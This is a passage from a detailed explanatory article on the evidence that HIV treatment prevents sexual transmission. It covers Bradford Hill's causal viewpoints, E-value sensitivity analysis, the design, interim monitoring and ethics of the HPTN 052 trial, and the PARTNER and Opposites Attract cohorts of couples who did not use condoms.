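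These are reasonable objections, but the first applies equally to the favourable studies, because a change in sexual behaviour can create the appearance of a treatment effect as well as hide one. Nosyk and colleagues acknowledged that unmeasured confounding could affect all the population studies, yet they looked for specific faults mainly in the unfavourable ones. Two years later, *Lack of Effectiveness of Antiretroviral Therapy in Preventing HIV Infection* (Birungi, Min and colleagues, 2015) reported another exception, among couples in Uganda. In Hill's view, a different result from a different kind of inquiry does not refute the original evidence. That is sensible, but it also lets a reviewer declare consistency after almost any mixture of results.

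### Two estimates of 92%

For couples, the review drew on two observational estimates that predated the HPTN 052 results. *Sexual transmission of HIV according to viral load and antiretroviral therapy* (Attia, Egger and colleagues, 2009) pooled 11 cohorts with 5,021 heterosexual couples and 461 infections. Treated patients transmitted HIV at a rate of 0.46 per 100 person-years (confidence interval 0.19 to 1.09). This rate was 92% lower than the rate for untreated patients, but it was based on five infections.

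None of the five came from a patient known to have a viral load below 400. But only two of the cohorts had data on such patients, and the upper limit on their rate was 1.27 per 100 person-years. By the rule for zero counts, that corresponds to about 290 person-years of follow-up. The pooled data were also too sparse to separate couples by condom use, other infections or type of sex.

The second estimate came from *Heterosexual HIV-1 transmission after initiation of antiretroviral therapy* (Donnell, Baeten and colleagues, 2010), which followed 3,381 heterosexual couples in seven African countries for up to two years. Researchers had recruited the couples for a trial of a herpes drug. At the start, none of the infected partners qualified for ART under national guidelines, which generally recommended it once the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, fell below 200 to 250 per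 microlitre of blood. During the study, 349 people began treatment. Only one of the 103 linked transmissions came from a treated partner.

Transmission rates were 0.37 per 100 person-years with treatment and 2.24 without, a reduction of 83%. Adjusting for CD4 count and time in the study increased the estimated reduction to 92% (rate ratio 0.08, interval 0.00 to 0.57). The estimate grew because the people who started treatment were sicker, and sicker people transmit more. The Madrid clinic's data had the same bias.

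Even the single infection in a treated couple is weak evidence that suppressed virus can spread. The woman had been on treatment for 18 days when her partner tested negative, and he tested positive 90 days later. He probably caught the virus before the drugs had fully suppressed hers, in which case the Swiss conditions would not have been met. Donnell and colleagues still counted the infection as occurring during treatment, because they classed any three-month period with some treatment as treated.

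Treatment made a statistically significant difference only among people with CD4 counts below 200, where untreated people transmitted HIV just eight times and treated people not at all. At higher counts, Donnell and colleagues had too little follow-up of treated couples for a reliable estimate. HPTN 052 enrolled people with counts of 350 to 550, so this cohort could not have shown whether early treatment reduced transmission.

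### How strong would a confounder have to be?

Hill put strength first on his list because a large effect is hard to explain by confounding. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers. Another habit could explain that only if it was so closely linked to smoking that researchers would easily notice it. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers, and Hill found it much easier to imagine that diet or lack of exercise explained that difference.

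VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this intuition into a number. Suppose that an unmeasured factor multiplies the risk of the outcome by *a*, and is *b* times as common in one group as in the other. The largest ratio it can produce between the groups, if the treatment itself does nothing, is

B = *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

In the background section's example of the useless pill, less careful couples had 10 times the infection rate of careful ones and were 4 times as common among non-buyers as among buyers. The formula gives 40/13, or about 3.1, and the actual ratio was 82/28, or about 2.9.

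The E-value is the answer when *a* and *b* are equal. Setting both to E and B to the observed risk ratio RR gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a protective treatment, the risk ratio is below 1, so the analyst takes its inverse before calculating the E-value. A confounder whose association with either the treatment or the outcome is weaker than the E-value can still explain the result if its other association is strong enough. The pill's E-value is 5.3, but condom habits with risk ratios of 10 and 4 were enough to explain its apparent effect.

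| Donnell and colleagues' result | Rate ratio | Inverse | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.08 | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| With one more infection in the treated group (approximate) | 0.16 | 6.25 | 12.0 |
| Weak end of the confidence interval | 0.57 | 1.75 | 2.9 |

An unmeasured factor could explain away the best estimate only if it raised the risk of transmission 24.5 times and was also 24.5 times as common among the untreated. It is hard to think of one. Condom use did increase after people began treatment, with unprotected sex falling from 6.2% of visits to 3.7%, a ratio of 1.7. The bias a factor causes cannot exceed its imbalance between the groups, however strongly it affects the outcome. The reported change in condom use could therefore account for a ratio of 1.7 at most, far less than the 12.5 implied by the estimate of 0.08. When Donnell and colleagues adjusted for this change,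 their estimate moved only from 0.08 to 0.09.

At the weak end of the interval, the reduction is only 43%, and a confounder with two ratios of 2.9 could produce it. VanderWeele and Ding regard twofold or threefold associations as uncommon in biomedical research, and a factor with two of them as rarer still, but they do occur. *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* (2026) treats the E-value of the confidence limit as more informative than that of the best estimate. The two E-values differ greatly for Donnell's cohort.

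VanderWeele and Ding's main example is a Brazilian study in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies who were exclusively breastfed. The E-value was 7.2 for the estimate and 3.0 for the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect. Donnell and colleagues found an effect three times as large, but that end of their interval was no more robust to confounding, because the rate in the treated group was based on a single infection. A large ratio based on one or two events may be no more robust to confounding than a moderate ratio based on many.

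Here 2.9 is probably too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that confounding favours the treatment, whereas the main known confounder, illness, worked against it. But the E-value covers only confounding, not selection, measurement error or selective reporting.

### Effects too large to need a trial

Some treatments work so obviously that they don't need a randomised trial. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary*, describe a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The mother closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes loose within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed in place for 720 ten-second periods. Counting half an event across all 720, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a rate ratio of 1,440. Elsewhere, the technique worked in 15 of 19 children.

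Glasziou and colleagues suggested that an effect is very likely to be real if the P value is below 0.01 and the rate ratio is beyond 10. They based the ratio threshold on simulations in which only implausibly strong confounders produced ratios beyond 5 to 10. This is consistent with the E-values for ratios of 5 and 10, which are 9.5 and 19.5. Glasziou and colleagues contrasted such effects with those reported for hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where observational studies with ratios of around 2 had misled doctors. A ratio of 2 has an E-value of 3.4, so bias has produced false findings with higher E-values than that of the end of Donnell and colleagues' interval closest to no effect.

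Taken literally, the rule would have made HPTN 052 unnecessary by 2010, since Donnell and colleagues had a P value of 0.004 and a ratio of 12.5. But one more infection in the treated group would have roughly halved the ratio and put it below the threshold. Glasziou and colleagues' example of surgery for heartburn is much firmer, because the ratio was 22 and even the lower end of its interval, 9.8 to 49, was close to 10.

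They also stressed that the rule is easiest to apply when the outcome without treatment is predictable, as with a lodged bead, which stays where it is. Most of the untreated couples in Donnell's cohort would have had no infection in any given year, so no individual couple could show that treatment had worked. Glasziou and colleagues called the threshold a matter of judgement and wanted it tested on more data. For rare events, a better version would require the whole confidence interval, not just the best estimate, to lie beyond 10.

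### Which viewpoints separate cause from bias

A viewpoint helps only if a real effect and a bias would lead to different observations. Specificity can help distinguish them. In British Columbia, HIV diagnoses fell while syphilis, gonorrhoea, chlamydia and hepatitis C held steady or rose. If more careful behaviour explained the fall, those infections should have fallen too. But Nosyk and colleagues cite a cohort of drug users in which hepatitis C fell together with HIV, which suggests that safer injecting played a part there. The cohort's investigators named safer injecting as one possible explanation. Another was that hepatitis C had already infected most of those at risk.

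Researchers now build such comparisons into their studies. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations* (2023) examines whether people vaccinated against shingles develop less dementia, then repeats the analysis for influenza vaccination. If both vaccines appear equally protective, the more likely explanation is that people who accept vaccines differ from those who don't.

The gradient among the Rakai couples is hard to explain by confounding. Quinn and colleagues had assumed that every infection came from the study partner, but Fideli and colleagues found the same gradient when they used genetic sequencing to check the source of infection. The gradient in British Columbia is much weaker evidence. More people took the drugs each year and fewer were diagnosed with HIV, but anything else that grew steadily between 1996 and 2009 would also correlate with the fall in diagnoses.

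Temporality rules out reverse causation and little else. In a before-and-after comparison the measure always comes first, whatever else changed at the same time.

Consistency can mislead because similar studies can share a bias. Hill borrowed an example from the statistician J. A. Heady, in which researchers ask patients having ulcer surgery about recent crises at home and compare them with patients having hernia surgery. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation. The ulcer patients will report more crises even if crises do not cause ulcers, and repeating the study will produce the same misleading result.

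Studies of HIV treatment in couples may have had a similar problem. Many people started treatment only after years with the virus, and a study could include only partners who were still uninfected then. Those partners may have been the ones who used condoms, had little sex or were biologically hard to infect. Any number of cohorts with this bias could agree and still exaggerate the benefit. Hill gave more weight to similar results from quite different methods, and Nosyk and colleagues had a good case on this point, because a bias in the choice of couples would not affect measurements of virus in semen or the number of diagnoses in a province.

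Plausibility and analogy add little, because people usually have a mechanism in mind when they propose a treatment, and a reviewer can nearly always find a parallel. Hill said that nobody should demand plausibility, since it depends on the knowledge of the day. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it absurd to blame typhus on a ship's vermin, though lice do spread it. Plausible ideas also fail, as in the trial that supplied Donnell's couples, where the herpes drug lowered HIV viral load slightly but did not reduce HIV transmission.

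The viewpoints therefore differ too much in value to be simply counted. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, defend Hill against his followers, who teach the list as a checklist with no method for deciding when a viewpoint is satisfied or what the total means. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, is more critical of the list itself, arguing that some of the considerations depend on so many assumptions about what would have happened otherwise that they can be of little help. The technique for removing a bead from the nostril supports both arguments, because Glasziou and colleagues found no consistency, coherence, specificity or dose-response relation for it, yet it plainly works. Nosyk and colleagues judged that HIV treatment satisfied every viewpoint, but the generalisation to other groups was still open to dispute.

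Nosyk and colleagues made a stronger case for expanding treatment than for generalising its effect on transmission. Hill thought that the evidence needed for action should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, but very strong evidence was needed before making people give up smoking or foods they liked. Nosyk and colleagues pointed out that 2.5 million people had caught HIV in 2010, and that only 54% of infected people with severe immune deficiency were on treatment. Treating the rest would save lives even if it prevented no infections. That is a good reason to expand treatment, but it isn't evidence of how much treatment reduces transmission between, for example, two men.

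*Homosexual men in HIV serodiscordant relationships* (2015) puts the risk of transmission through anal sex at around ten times that through vaginal sex, and warns against simply extrapolating from heterosexual couples. Even if treatment reduced both risks by 92%, the remaining risk from anal sex would still be around ten times as high. Nosyk and colleagues could use Bradford Hill's viewpoints to argue that treatment protects gay men too, but researchers had to follow gay couples to find out how much risk remained.

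## What the HPTN 052 trial tested and found

In the cohorts of couples, doctors and patients decided when treatment began, so treated people differed from untreated ones in health and perhaps in how cautious they were. HPTN 052 assigned the timing at random. The HIV Prevention Trials Network (HPTN), a research group funded by the US government, approved work on a protocol in 2000, began a pilot in 2005 and enrolled most of the couples between June 2007 and May 2010.

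Staff at 13 sites in Botswana, Brazil, India, Kenya, Malawi, South Africa, Thailand, the United States and Zimbabwe screened 10,838 people to find 1,763 couples. The infected partner's CD4 count, which measures the immune cells that HIV destroys, had to be between 350 and 550. A healthy adult usually has more than 500, and opportunistic infections become common below 200. The infected participants were therefore mostly well, and local guidelines did not yet call for treating them.

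The investigators randomly assigned 886 couples to early therapy, in which the infected partner started ART at once. In the other 877 couples, the infected partner started ART only after two consecutive CD4 counts of 250 or less, or an AIDS-related illness. Both groups received condoms, couples counselling, treatment for other sexually transmitted infections and an HIV test for the uninfected partner every three months. The investigators randomised couples separately at each site so that a site with many infections could not supply most of one group.

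The groups began with similar CD4 counts (medians of 442 and 428), the same typical viral load and similar sexual behaviour. However, 19% of the uninfected men in the early group had been circumcised, compared with 14% in the delayed group. If circumcision prevents somewhat more than half of infections in men, that imbalance would lower the infection rate among men in the early group by about 3%. In a trial of this size, randomisation keeps such chance differences small.

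The statisticians planned for a much smaller effect than the trial found. They expected 13.2% of partners in the delayed group and 8.3% in the early group to catch HIV over six and a half years, 188 people in all. That corresponds to a 39% lower rate in the early group. With 1,750 couples, the trial had at least an 87% chance of detecting it. The forecast was presumably modest partly because they expected everyone in the delayed group to start treatment eventually, after which the groups would no longer differ.

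The main analysis followed the intention-to-treat principle, counting each couple in its randomly assigned group, whatever drugs the infected partner actually took. By pill count, 79% of the early group took at least 95% of their medicine, and treatment failed to control the virus in 5%. By May 2011, 26% of the delayed group had begun treatment. Dropping the early patients who missed pills and moving the delayed patients who had started into the treated group would bring back the confounding that randomisation had removed. People who miss pills may be less careful in other ways, and the delayed patients who had reached the threshold for treatment were sicker. Keeping everyone in their assigned group usually makes the treatment look somewhat weaker than it is.

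### Tracing each infection

If someone catches HIV from a person other than their partner, that infection provides no evidence about whether treatment made the partner less infectious. HIV mutates as it multiplies, so two people's viruses differ more the longer ago those viruses had a common ancestor. Eshleman, Hudelson and colleagues used these differences in *Analysis of Genetic Linkage of HIV From Couples* to classify 38 of the 39 infections recorded by April 2011. They had no samples for the remaining one.

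1. They read 1,302 letters of a viral gene called *pol*, from two blood samples per person where possible. They did the same for 80 infected participants from other couples, because strangers in one town may carry similar viruses. The gene changes slowly, by about 0.65% a year in these samples, so it still allowed a comparison when the partners had given blood more than a year apart.
2. Software arranged the sequences in a family tree. Eshleman and colleagues provisionally called an infection linked if all of the couple's sequences sat together on a branch of their own. This was so in 30 of the 38 cases.
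3. Separately, they calculated a probability of linkage from the similarity of the two partners' viruses, which gave 27 linked cases.
4. For 12 cases, including all the doubtful ones, they sequenced part of another gene, *env*, in many individual viruses from each person. The first method had read only an average of each person's viruses.

The calculation in the third step uses Bayes' theorem:

P(linked | *s*) = *p*₀*f*₁(*s*) / [*p*₀*f*₁(*s*) + (1 − *p*₀)*f*₀(*s*)]

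Here *s* is the similarity between two sequences, *f*₁(*s*) is how common that similarity is when the infections are linked, and *f*₀(*s*) is how common it is between unrelated people. Eshleman and colleagues estimated *f*₁ from pairs of samples taken from the same person. *p*₀ is the overall share of infections that are linked, about three-quarters. If a given similarity is 20 times as common in linked pairs as in unrelated ones, the probability of linkage is about 98%. Most real cases were clearer. For example, one couple's viruses were 98.5% identical, which gave a linkage probability of 1.00, and another's were 92.2% identical, which gave a probability of 0.00.

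The tree and the calculation agreed in 35 cases. Deeper sequencing changed the classification of one infection from unlinked to linked and settled one of the three disagreements. The final count was 29 linked, 7 unlinked and 2 undetermined. The main trial result included only 28 linked infections because the other link was established after the monitoring board had met.

The laboratory staff did not know which group each couple belonged to, and neither did the three outside experts who reviewed their work. Otherwise, someone who believed in the treatment could have attributed infections in the early group to people outside the couple. The partners' own reports also support the classification. Of the seven people with unlinked infections, four had reported more than one sexual partner in the previous three months, while none of those with linked infections had. Two people with linked infections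 had reported no partner, which suggests that participants did not always describe their sex lives accurately.

### When the board could stop the trial

Investigators who see results accumulate may change how they treat or recruit people, so an independent data and safety monitoring board compares the trial groups' results instead. The board sees analyses the investigators do not, and may recommend stopping a trial that is unsafe, has met its objectives or is unlikely to meet them (HPTN, 2016). The board for HPTN 052 reviewed the data twice a year.

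Reviewing a trial's data repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If the treatment does nothing, a conventional test gives a false positive 5% of the time, but a board that applied the test at four evenly spaced points and stopped at the first positive result would get one about 13% of the time. The usual remedy is an O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which requires very strong evidence at early reviews and relaxes towards the conventional standard by the end. HPTN 052 used a version by Lan and DeMets, which sets the threshold according to the share of expected events that have occurred, so the reviews need not fall on exact dates.

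The boundary applied to the first serious event in each couple, which could be death or an advanced AIDS illness in the infected partner, or HIV infection in the other. The statisticians planned for 340 such events. By February 2011 there had been 102, with 23 in the early group and 79 in the delayed group, for a hazard ratio of 0.28.

To stop the trial for benefit, the data had to rule out a hazard ratio of 0.80 or more. Showing that early therapy did some good was not enough. The test measures how far the observed ratio lies from 0.80, relative to its margin of error:

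*z* = (ln 0.80 − ln 0.28) / √(1/23 + 1/79) ≈ 4.43

At 30% of the planned events, the threshold for stopping was a *z* of 3.93. Chance alone produces a *z* that far from zero about once in 12,000 tests, compared with once in 20 for the conventional cut-off of 1.96. On 28 April 2011 the board recommended releasing the results. The 102 events included all 39 new infections, which split 4 to 35, and the deaths and illnesses, which split 19 to 44. The case for stopping therefore rested on both patients' own health and their partners' safety.

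Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate benefits, because they are more likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look better. This is less of a concern for HPTN 052, because its 28 linked infections split 1 to 27 between the early and delayed groups. If early therapy had cut transmission by the planned 39%, the split would have been roughly 11 to 17, which is too close to support a conclusion. If treatment had no effect and each infection was equally likely to fall in either group, the chance of one or none in the early group would be about 1 in 9 million. *Antiretroviral Therapy for the Prevention of HIV-1 Transmission* (Cohen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) later reported a fuller count for the period up to May 2011, with 36 linked infections in the delayed group and still one in the early group.

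### Linked infections and all infections

After the release, the investigators offered ART to everyone and continued to follow the couples until May 2015.

| Infections | Early therapy | Delayed therapy | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked, to February 2011 | 1 | 27 | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.27) | 96% |
| All, to February 2011 | 4 | 35 | 0.11 (0.04 to 0.32) | 89% |
| Linked, whole trial | 3 | 43 | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.22) | 93% |
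| All, whole trial | 19 | 59 | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.53) | 69% |

The reduction in all infections measures how much a partner's early treatment lowers an uninfected person's risk of HIV, while the reduction in linked infections measures how much less infectious treatment makes the partner. The two differ widely over the whole trial because treatment could not prevent infections from outside the couple. The early group had 14 of these and the delayed group had 12. Even if nobody in the early group had infected their study partner, those 14 infections would have limited the reduction in all infections to about 77%.

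Tracing infections to their source mattered most after May 2011, when most of the delayed group had started treatment. In that period, 2 infections in the early group and 7 in the delayed group were linked to the enrolled partner, a reduction of 73%, though with so few cases the confidence interval still included no effect. Counting all infections, there were 15 in the early group and 17 in the delayed group, a reduction of only 16%, which on its own could suggest that the benefit had worn off.

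The unlinked infections also provide a check on the trial. Treating one partner should not stop the other from catching HIV from someone else, so unlinked infections should be about equally common in both groups. They were, at about 0.3 per 100 person-years in each. Syphilis provided a similar check on the British Columbia figures, but everyone's behaviour there could have changed over time, whereas HPTN 052 assigned couples to groups at random.

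### Infections after treatment began

The one linked infection in the early group by 2011 probably happened before treatment began. In *HIV-1 Transmission during Early Antiretroviral Therapy*, Ping, Jabara and colleagues (2013) estimated its date from the diversity of the virus in the newly infected partner. A new infection usually starts from one or a few viruses, and their descendants accumulate mutations at a roughly known rate. They estimated that the infection occurred about 40 days before it was diagnosed, or 5 days before the other partner's first dose. The interval around this estimate ran from 18 days before treatment to 10 days after it began, and the treated partner's viral load was first recorded below 400 copies on day 30. The intention-to-treat analysis rightly counted the case, since a couple who choose early treatment also face the risk of the first few weeks.

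Over the whole trial, eight linked infections were diagnosed after the infected partner had started ART. Cohen and colleagues concluded that four probably happened before the drugs had suppressed the virus and four after treatment had failed. They found no linked infection while the virus was stably suppressed.

Two of the eight cases are less clear. In one, the last viral load before the estimated date of infection was only 617 copies. In the other, the uninfected partner went 559 days between tests. The infected partner had more than 10,000 copies early in that gap, but the last two measurements were below 400, so the infection could have happened before or after the viral load fell. Cohen and colleagues judged that the infected partner most likely had detectable virus in all eight cases, but acknowledged that nobody could measure the viral load at the moment of transmission.

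The finding of no infections under viral suppression is also observational, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The trial randomised who was offered early treatment, not whose virus stayed suppressed, and people who take every pill may also use condoms more reliably.

### Condoms and the size of the remaining risk

HPTN 052 measured the added benefit of early treatment for couples who already had condoms and regular counselling, so it left the absolute risk of transmission without condoms unknown. *Partners of people on ART* (Rodger, Bruun and colleagues, 2012), the design paper for PARTNER, noted this and the lack of data on anal sex between men. The trial enrolled 37 male couples, and 97% of its couples were heterosexual. By April 2011, two of the initially uninfected men in male couples had caught HIV, both from someone outside the study.

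Both groups reported near-constant condom use, which lowered the number of infections in both but cannot explain the difference between them. Estimating the risk without condoms requires assuming that treatment removes the same proportion of a higher starting risk. The untreated Rakai couples, most of whom never used condoms, had 11.8 infections per 100 person-years. A 96% reduction would leave about 0.5, with a range of 0.1 to 3.2 across the trial's confidence interval. This estimate is pessimistic, because it starts from a high rate and includes people whose virus was not yet suppressed, but it shows how much risk a 96% reduction can leave.

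The trial could not test the Swiss figure of 1 in 100,000 per act either, which is about 0.04 infections per 100 couple-years at three acts a month. The upper limit for linked infections in the early group was 0.32 per 100 person-years up to May 2011, about what the Swiss Commission had predicted. Including the later years lowered it to 0.2. The early group contributed 4,325 person-years over the whole trial, roughly half of what would be needed to confirm the Swiss figure, and nearly all of its members reported using condoms.

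The couples were also unusual in being stable, open with each other about HIV and willing to attend a clinic every three months. Like the cohorts, the trial could include only partners who were still uninfected, and these people may have been harder to infect than most. Randomisation spread them evenly between the groups, so they do not bias the comparison, but they make it harder to apply the infection rates to other couples.

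Most patients in the early group kept taking the drugs while they felt well, which the Swiss Commission had doubted patients would do. However, they had free medicine and counselling at every visit about taking it.

### The dispute over delaying treatment

Doctors can justify assigning a patient's treatment at random when the expert community is uncertain which option is better. Ethicists call this condition equipoise, and it would also apply to withholding an AI safeguard from some users. HPTN 052 ran for so long that expert opinion changed during the trial.

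At first, the early-treatment group was the more controversial one. Cohen, McCauley and Gamble, in *HIV treatment as prevention and HPTN 052*, recall three objections to the original plan: free ART might be coercive in countries where few people could get it, the trial would treat people sooner than guidelines advised, and couples who trusted the drugs might stop using condoms. According to BMJ's *Ethical challenges threaten vital research on ART and HIV transmission* (2012), several ethics boards warned against starting ART before the CD4 count fell below 200. The investigators responded by telling volunteers where else they could get treatment, explaining the possible drawbacks of starting early and repeating the counselling throughout the trial. They considered a comparison of early and delayed therapy "the only plausible and ethical design".

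By 2009 it had become harder to justify withholding early treatment from HPTN 052's delayed group. The Swiss Commission had declared the question of transmission settled, and observational studies increasingly favoured earlier treatment for the patient's own sake. A randomised trial in Haiti, CIPRA, then found that patients who started ART early fared better than those who waited. HPTN 052's monitoring board met urgently in July 2009 and advised continuing the trial without changes. The Haitian patients had been much sicker than those in HPTN 052. They entered with an average CD4 count of 287, and those who waited started treatment at about 160.

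In November 2009 the World Health Organization raised its recommended CD4 threshold for starting treatment from 200 to 350 cells per cubic millimetre. A participant in the delayed group with a count of 300 now qualified for treatment under international advice but not under the trial's protocol. The investigators told all participants about the new advice and where they could get ART locally. They kept the design and continued enrolling couples for another six months. Cohen and colleagues argue that the trial's purpose was to supply "Level 1 evidence" for policies that rested on weaker results, and that nobody yet knew how much ART reduced transmission or for how long.

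Their argument was stronger for transmission than for the patients' own health. Donnell's cohort study, published in 2010, was compatible with a reduction as small as 43%, and a health ministry deciding whether to pay for millions of early treatments needed a better estimate. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, a later history of the controversy, describes 250 as a threshold already known to be too low for patients' own health, although the most convincing trial on that point had not yet finished. The delay did harm patients. By February 2011 the delayed group had 65 serious illnesses or deaths, compared with 40 in the early group, and 17 cases of tuberculosis outside the lungs, compared with 3. The difference in deaths, 13 against 10, could easily be due to chance.

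Keeping the old threshold did less harm to the partners than the total of 27 infections suggests. In 17 of the 28 linked transmissions, the infected partner's last CD4 count had been above 350, where even the new guidelines did not yet advise treatment. At most 11 happened at counts where the new guidelines advised treatment, and some of those may have come before November 2009. The trial was useful because a policy of treating everyone below 350 would not have prevented most of these transmissions.

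The BMJ commentary contrasts the trial with a principle that Hayes and Mabey proposed in 1997, that a trial should not put its control communities at a disadvantage. A strict reading of that principle would have required the investigators to raise the delayed group's threshold in 2009. That would have protected some participants, but it would also have reduced the difference between the groups and delayed the answer. Cohen, McCauley and Sugarman (2012), the trial's principal investigator, coordinator and ethicist, give the fullest defence of the decision not to raise the threshold in *Establishing HIV treatment as prevention in the HIV Prevention Trials Network 052*, though they acknowledge that others may see the issues differently.

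Genetic linkage testing raised another ethical question about whether to tell participants that an infection had come from outside the couple. The information was part of the newly infected person's medical history, but disclosing it could expose an affair.

After the results were released, the investigators offered ART to everyone in the delayed group. At first 17% declined, most often because they felt healthy or thought their CD4 count was too high, but a year later 83% of those still in follow-up were taking it. The group's rate of linked infection fell from 2.1 per 100 person-years before the release to 0.3 afterwards.

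## Evidence after the trial: cohorts of couples and trials in whole communities

HPTN 052 did not establish how much risk remains for couples who rely on treatment alone, or whether treating more people reduces infections across a population. Researchers studied the first question in cohorts of couples with no control group, and the second in trials that randomised whole communities.

### Couples who had already stopped using condoms

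No investigator could ethically assign couples to have sex without condoms, and the counselling in a trial like HPTN 052 encourages condom use. In 2016, Rodger and colleagues reviewed the earlier studies and found only 330 couple-years without condoms in total. Even with no infections, the upper limit on the risk would be about 1.1 per 100 couple-years. *Systematic Review of HIV Transmission between Heterosexual Serodiscordant Couples* (2013) gives an upper limit of 0.05 for people with confirmed viral suppression, but most follow-up in such studies came from couples who said they always used condoms.

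The PARTNER investigators therefore enrolled couples who had already chosen to have sex without condoms, recruiting them at 75 clinics in 14 European countries. In each couple, one partner was on ART and the other knew about the HIV, and they had had sex without a condom in the past month. Staff still recommended condoms at every contact. Because some European countries prosecute people for exposing a partner to HIV, the investigators recruited only where they judged a conviction very unlikely. The first phase, from 2010 to 2014, included heterosexual and gay couples. The second, PARTNER2, continued with gay couples until 2018.

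A smaller study, Opposites Attract, followed 343 male couples in Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Its investigators enrolled couples regardless of whether they used condoms or the infected partner took ART, then analysed the relevant periods separately.

Both studies counted exposure strictly. In PARTNER, couples filled in questionnaires about sex every four to six months, and clinic staff never saw the answers. The time between two HIV tests counted only if the couple had had sex without condoms, the uninfected partner had taken no preventive HIV drugs, and the other partner's latest viral load was below 200 copies and less than a year old. Among the gay couples, these rules excluded 479 of 2,072 couple-years: 153 because the couple reported no sex without condoms, 115 because they had used preventive drugs, 192 because some data were missing, and only 19 because of a raised viral load. Including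 time when condoms or preventive drugs protected the couple would have lowered the upper limit on the transmission rate without adding any evidence about treatment.

| Study | Couple-years counted | Sex acts without condoms | New infections | Linked infections | Upper limit per 100 couple-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER, heterosexual couples | 799 | about 36,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| PARTNER, gay couples, both phases | 1,593 | 76,088 | 15 | 0 | 0.23 |
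| Opposites Attract | 232 | 12,447 | 3 | 0 | 1.59 |

The figures for Opposites Attract come from *Viral suppression and HIV transmission in serodiscordant male couples* (2018).

Tracing the infections was harder than in HPTN 052, because a person with suppressed HIV has almost no virus in the blood to sequence. The PARTNER laboratory read viral DNA from the treated partner's blood cells. To count as linked, the partners' viruses had to share a branch of the family tree, as in HPTN 052, and differ at no more than 1.5% of sites in the *pol* gene. Among the gay couples, the partners' viruses always differed by more than 4%, whereas repeat samples from one person and samples from known transmission pairs typically differed by 0.4%. Six of the 15 newly infected men had a different subtype of HIV from their partner's.

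The men's own accounts fit these results. Rodger and colleagues reported in 2019 that 13 of the 15 gave a likely source, and ten of those 13 had recently had sex without condoms with someone else. Another six men caught HIV during periods that did not count towards the total. Those infections were also unlinked, so the strict rules on which periods counted had not hidden a transmission within a couple.

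### Why these studies needed no control group

HPTN 052 needed a control group because it measured how much treatment reduced transmission. The cohorts measured only the rate of transmission while the virus was suppressed and the couple used no condoms. They made no comparison between groups that confounding could distort, but these particular couples might have had no infections even without treatment.

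Without ART, it is very unlikely that there would have been no transmissions. From the number and type of sex acts, Rodger and colleagues estimated that receptive anal sex alone would have led to about 472 transmissions without ART, with an interval of 83 to 714. Even if the true figure were 83, there would be almost no chance of seeing none. The 15 infections from outside partners also show that the tests could detect new infections and that at least some of the men were susceptible.

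The Opposites Attract study was designed to compare HIV transmission from men with and without undetectable virus. Bavinton, Jin and colleagues (2014), in *The Opposites Attract Study of viral load, HIV treatment and HIV transmission*, assumed that 60% of the infected men would have undetectable virus and that the partners of the rest would catch HIV at a rate of 5 per 100 person-years. They planned to calculate an upper limit on the transmission rate if no linked infections occurred. By the end, 75% of the infected men had stayed suppressed throughout, and a third of their partners had taken preventive drugs daily. Only 5.8 person-years remained without either viral suppression or preventive drugs, according to Djiadeu, Begum and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of sexual transmission of HIV in the context of viral load*. At the assumed rate, that would produce 0.3 infections, too few for the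 planned comparison.

Selection is a more serious weakness. The gay couples in PARTNER had typically been having sex without condoms for a year before they joined, so the partners who were still uninfected may have been harder to infect than most, as in the earlier cohorts. About 23% of the couples in the first phase had been together for less than six months, and they had no linked infections either. But the investigators could not study very new relationships, and they had only eight couple-years of data from gay men in their first six months of treatment.

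The evidence is weaker for couples in which one partner has another sexually transmitted infection. The Swiss Statement applied only when no such infection was present. Gay couples in PARTNER had sex without condoms 6,090 times while one of them had such an infection, with no linked transmission. But for periods when the HIV-negative partner was the one infected, the upper limit on the HIV transmission rate was 3.17 per 100 couple-years, about 14 times the overall upper limit.

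### From "negligible" to "zero"

The PARTNER investigators planned their study assuming one transmission per 1,000 couple-years, a figure they took from the arguments in the Swiss Statement. In their first results, the upper limit on the transmission rate for receptive anal sex with ejaculation was about 2.2 per 100 couple-years, which would add up to a 20% risk over ten years. Rodger and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they could not directly answer from their results whether sex without condoms was safe. By 2019, longer follow-up of gay couples had lowered the upper limit to 0.57 per 100 couple-years, or about 5.5% over ten years.

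Djiadeu and colleagues, writing for Canada's public health agency, pooled PARTNER and Opposites Attract and reported an upper limit of 0.10 per 100 person-years, down from 0.28 in the agency's 2018 review. Their figure is probably somewhat too low. The three rows of the table add up to 2,624 couple-years, which gives a limit of 0.14 under the rule for zero counts. Djiadeu and colleagues used a random-effects model, which works poorly when every study has a count of zero. With either figure, the data rule out a risk much above one transmission in 700 couple-years.

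The three groups of couples do not confirm the Swiss figure of 1 in 100,000 per act. Confirming it would require 300,000 acts without condoms, and the couples reported about 125,000, so the upper limit on the risk is roughly 1 in 41,500 per act.

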